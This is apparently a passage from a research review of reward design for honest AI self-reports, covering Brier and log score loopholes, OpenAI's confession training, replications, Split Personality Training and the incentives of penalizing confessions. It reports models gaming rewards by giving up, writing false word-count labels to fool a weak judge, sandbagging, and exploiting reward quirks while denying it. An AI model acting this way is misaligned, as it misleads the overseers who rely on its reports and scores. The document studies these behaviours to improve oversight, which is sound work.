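The gap of 0.37 between confidence and accuracy is what one would expect from a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain. The Brier term almost closed this gap, with little or no loss of accuracy. On other tasks, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse than before training, and the Brier term roughly halved the error. The remaining gap of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar tasks the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

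The improvement came mainly from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had a gap of 0.09 even when prompted to skip that reasoning.

Tan and colleagues tested the loopholes. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a similar set of questions after training with different rewards.

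| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | About 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the theory predicts, the double Brier score did proportionally the most damage on hard questions, where the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log score did more damage than the double Brier score. It makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, compared with 50% for the double Brier score.

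The results varied between datasets in ways the theory doesn't explain. On one set of mathematics problems, the double Brier score reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On another set, accuracy hardly changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time, where giving up should have earned a better score. Tan and colleagues don't settle when models find the loophole.

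Limiting the penalty can help here, although a cap encouraged larger violations in the earlier examples. Under the log score, a model has no reason to answer wrongly if the grader gives the score a low enough weight and keeps the stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1, so that no single answer can incur an enormous loss. Another rule also meets this standard in theory, but its penalty for confident errors is unlimited, and it lowered accuracy on the easiest problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

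### Confession training

A confidence score can show that an answer may be wrong, but not that the model took a shortcut to reach it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to report such behavior. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model then lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

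A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a test and then admits it still gets the full reward for cheating, plus a reward for the admission. The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter reports that 25% of the training included confessions.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke violations. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations the model failed to confess must be higher. For example, if the model had broken an instruction in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

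OpenAI found that failures to confess usually happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its own error, so most of these failures seem to have been mistakes.

A judge has to score the confessions, and the earlier experiments with monitors showed that models can learn to fool judges. OpenAI therefore ran a test with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge got worse at detecting failures. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

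*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how easy it is to tell the truth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat. Cheating is then more likely to earn the reward for the answer. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, and the judge can easily check. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, a true confession earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

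A successful false denial earns no more reward than the truth, unlike an undetected lie in the lie-detector experiment. If the judge accepts 90% of true confessions, honesty earns more reward on average when the judge rejects more than 10% of false denials. The threshold is probably higher in practice, since a model could learn which denials the judge tends to accept.

It is also unclear how long telling the truth will remain easier than lying. A model can simply claim that its answer is fine, which is easier than inventing an elaborate cover story. When the violation is subtle, checking that claim is as hard as checking the answer itself.

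Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model had read that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say why. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but an admission that leaves out the motive is much less useful to a developer.

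Confessions also cover only what the request asks about, so a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem that its written reasoning might have revealed. OpenAI described the method as a proof of concept and had not yet tried it at large scale.

### Replications and related methods

An independent researcher repeated the word-count experiment with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Confessions again became more honest over 100 training steps while the model kept labelling sentences with false word counts. However, the model never discovered this trick by itself, so the researcher had to ask for word counts in the prompt. The counts were false in most answers even before training.

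The researcher also scored the confessions with a program that counted the words. The replication therefore supports the claim that training on honest confessions works, but it doesn't test OpenAI's more surprising result that confessions improve even when the judge is weak.

When the prompt made models number every word before confessing, most of the false confessions disappeared, so these had mainly come from models failing to check their work. Telling the trained model that a reviewer would reject failed answers didn't make it less honest. But when the researcher ordered it to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

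If most false confessions are mistakes, training could make confessions more accurate by teaching the model to check its work more carefully, without making it more willing to disclose what it finds. A stricter test needs a model that already conceals its violations. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. When asked directly, the model never admitted to exploiting them.

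Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights that they switched on only after the model had answered. With these weights on, the model reviewed its own answer and reported whether anything was wrong. It flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that read the same answers flagged only 46.1% of the bad ones, so much of the information must have come from inside the trained model. The result was almost the same when the training included no examples related to reward hacking.

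Simply asking a model for a self-report may achieve much less than training it to disclose errors and uncertainty. In the case study *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model filled in a structured record of its work alongside its answer, and the record mirrored the answer.

### What if confessions led to penalties?

Confession training resembles legal leniency, but a company that reports itself usually still pays some penalty, whereas a model that confesses isn't penalized at all. Suppose cheating on a problem earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and a truthful report earns 1 point whether or not the model cheated. Cheating and confessing then earns 2 points, while honest work and a truthful report earn 1.3. Cheating still earns 0.7 points more, just as it would without confessions, so confessions reveal the cheating but don't discourage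 it.

Keeping the rewards separate also avoids one incentive to cheat. A judge may accept a confession to cheating more readily than a report that everything is in order, because a blatant violation is easy to prove. If the confession's reward also reinforced the answer, the model could get more reward by cheating and then confessing.

A developer with thousands of honest confessions might want to use them as evidence and take back the reward for cheating. Suppose the judge accepts every truthful report and rejects 40% of false denials. The table shows the average total reward under three rules, assuming training uses that total to shape both the answer and the report.

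| Rule | Cheat and confess | Cheat and deny | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report never affects the answer's reward | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| A confession or a rejected denial cancels all of the reward for cheating | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| A confession cancels 75% of it and a rejected denial cancels all of it | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Under the second rule, honest work earns the most on this problem, but a model that has cheated earns more by denying it than by confessing. On a harder problem, where an honest attempt earns only 0.1 for the answer and 1.1 in total, cheating and denying it earns the most. The developer would then lose confessions on the problems where a model has the most to gain from cheating.

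The third rule works like a self-report discount. Honest work still earns the most on the easier problem, and on the harder one the model cheats but reports it. But the margins are thin, and if the judge rejected only 30% of false denials, cheating and denying it would earn 1.4 and become the best option on both problems. None of the confession experiments tested such a partial penalty.

Developers could instead apply the penalty only to the answer and keep training the confession only for honesty. This would remove the direct reason to lie, but the model could still avoid the penalty by cheating in ways it doesn't recognize or report. The *ML Safety Newsletter* warns that confessions, like other monitoring tools, may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because models that misbehave and lie about it would score well, along with honest models that behave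 well.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from the self-report probe that Jiang and colleagues used as a monitor. With a penalty weight of 2, the policy cheated in only about 1% of its passing solutions late in training. But the probe also gave honest solutions an average penalty of 0.6 points, which rose to 0.75 as training continued. These results can't show whether a model would learn to lie in a confession, because the probe doesn't rely on confessions.

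Developers can more safely use confessions to repair the tasks. If a model confesses that it passed a test by printing the expected output, the developer can fix the test before the next training run without changing the reward for the confession. The promise not to penalize confessions must still be credible. A reward-seeking model, which acts on what it has learned about its grader, might stop confessing after reading that developers punish confessions, even if it was never punished for confessing in its own training.
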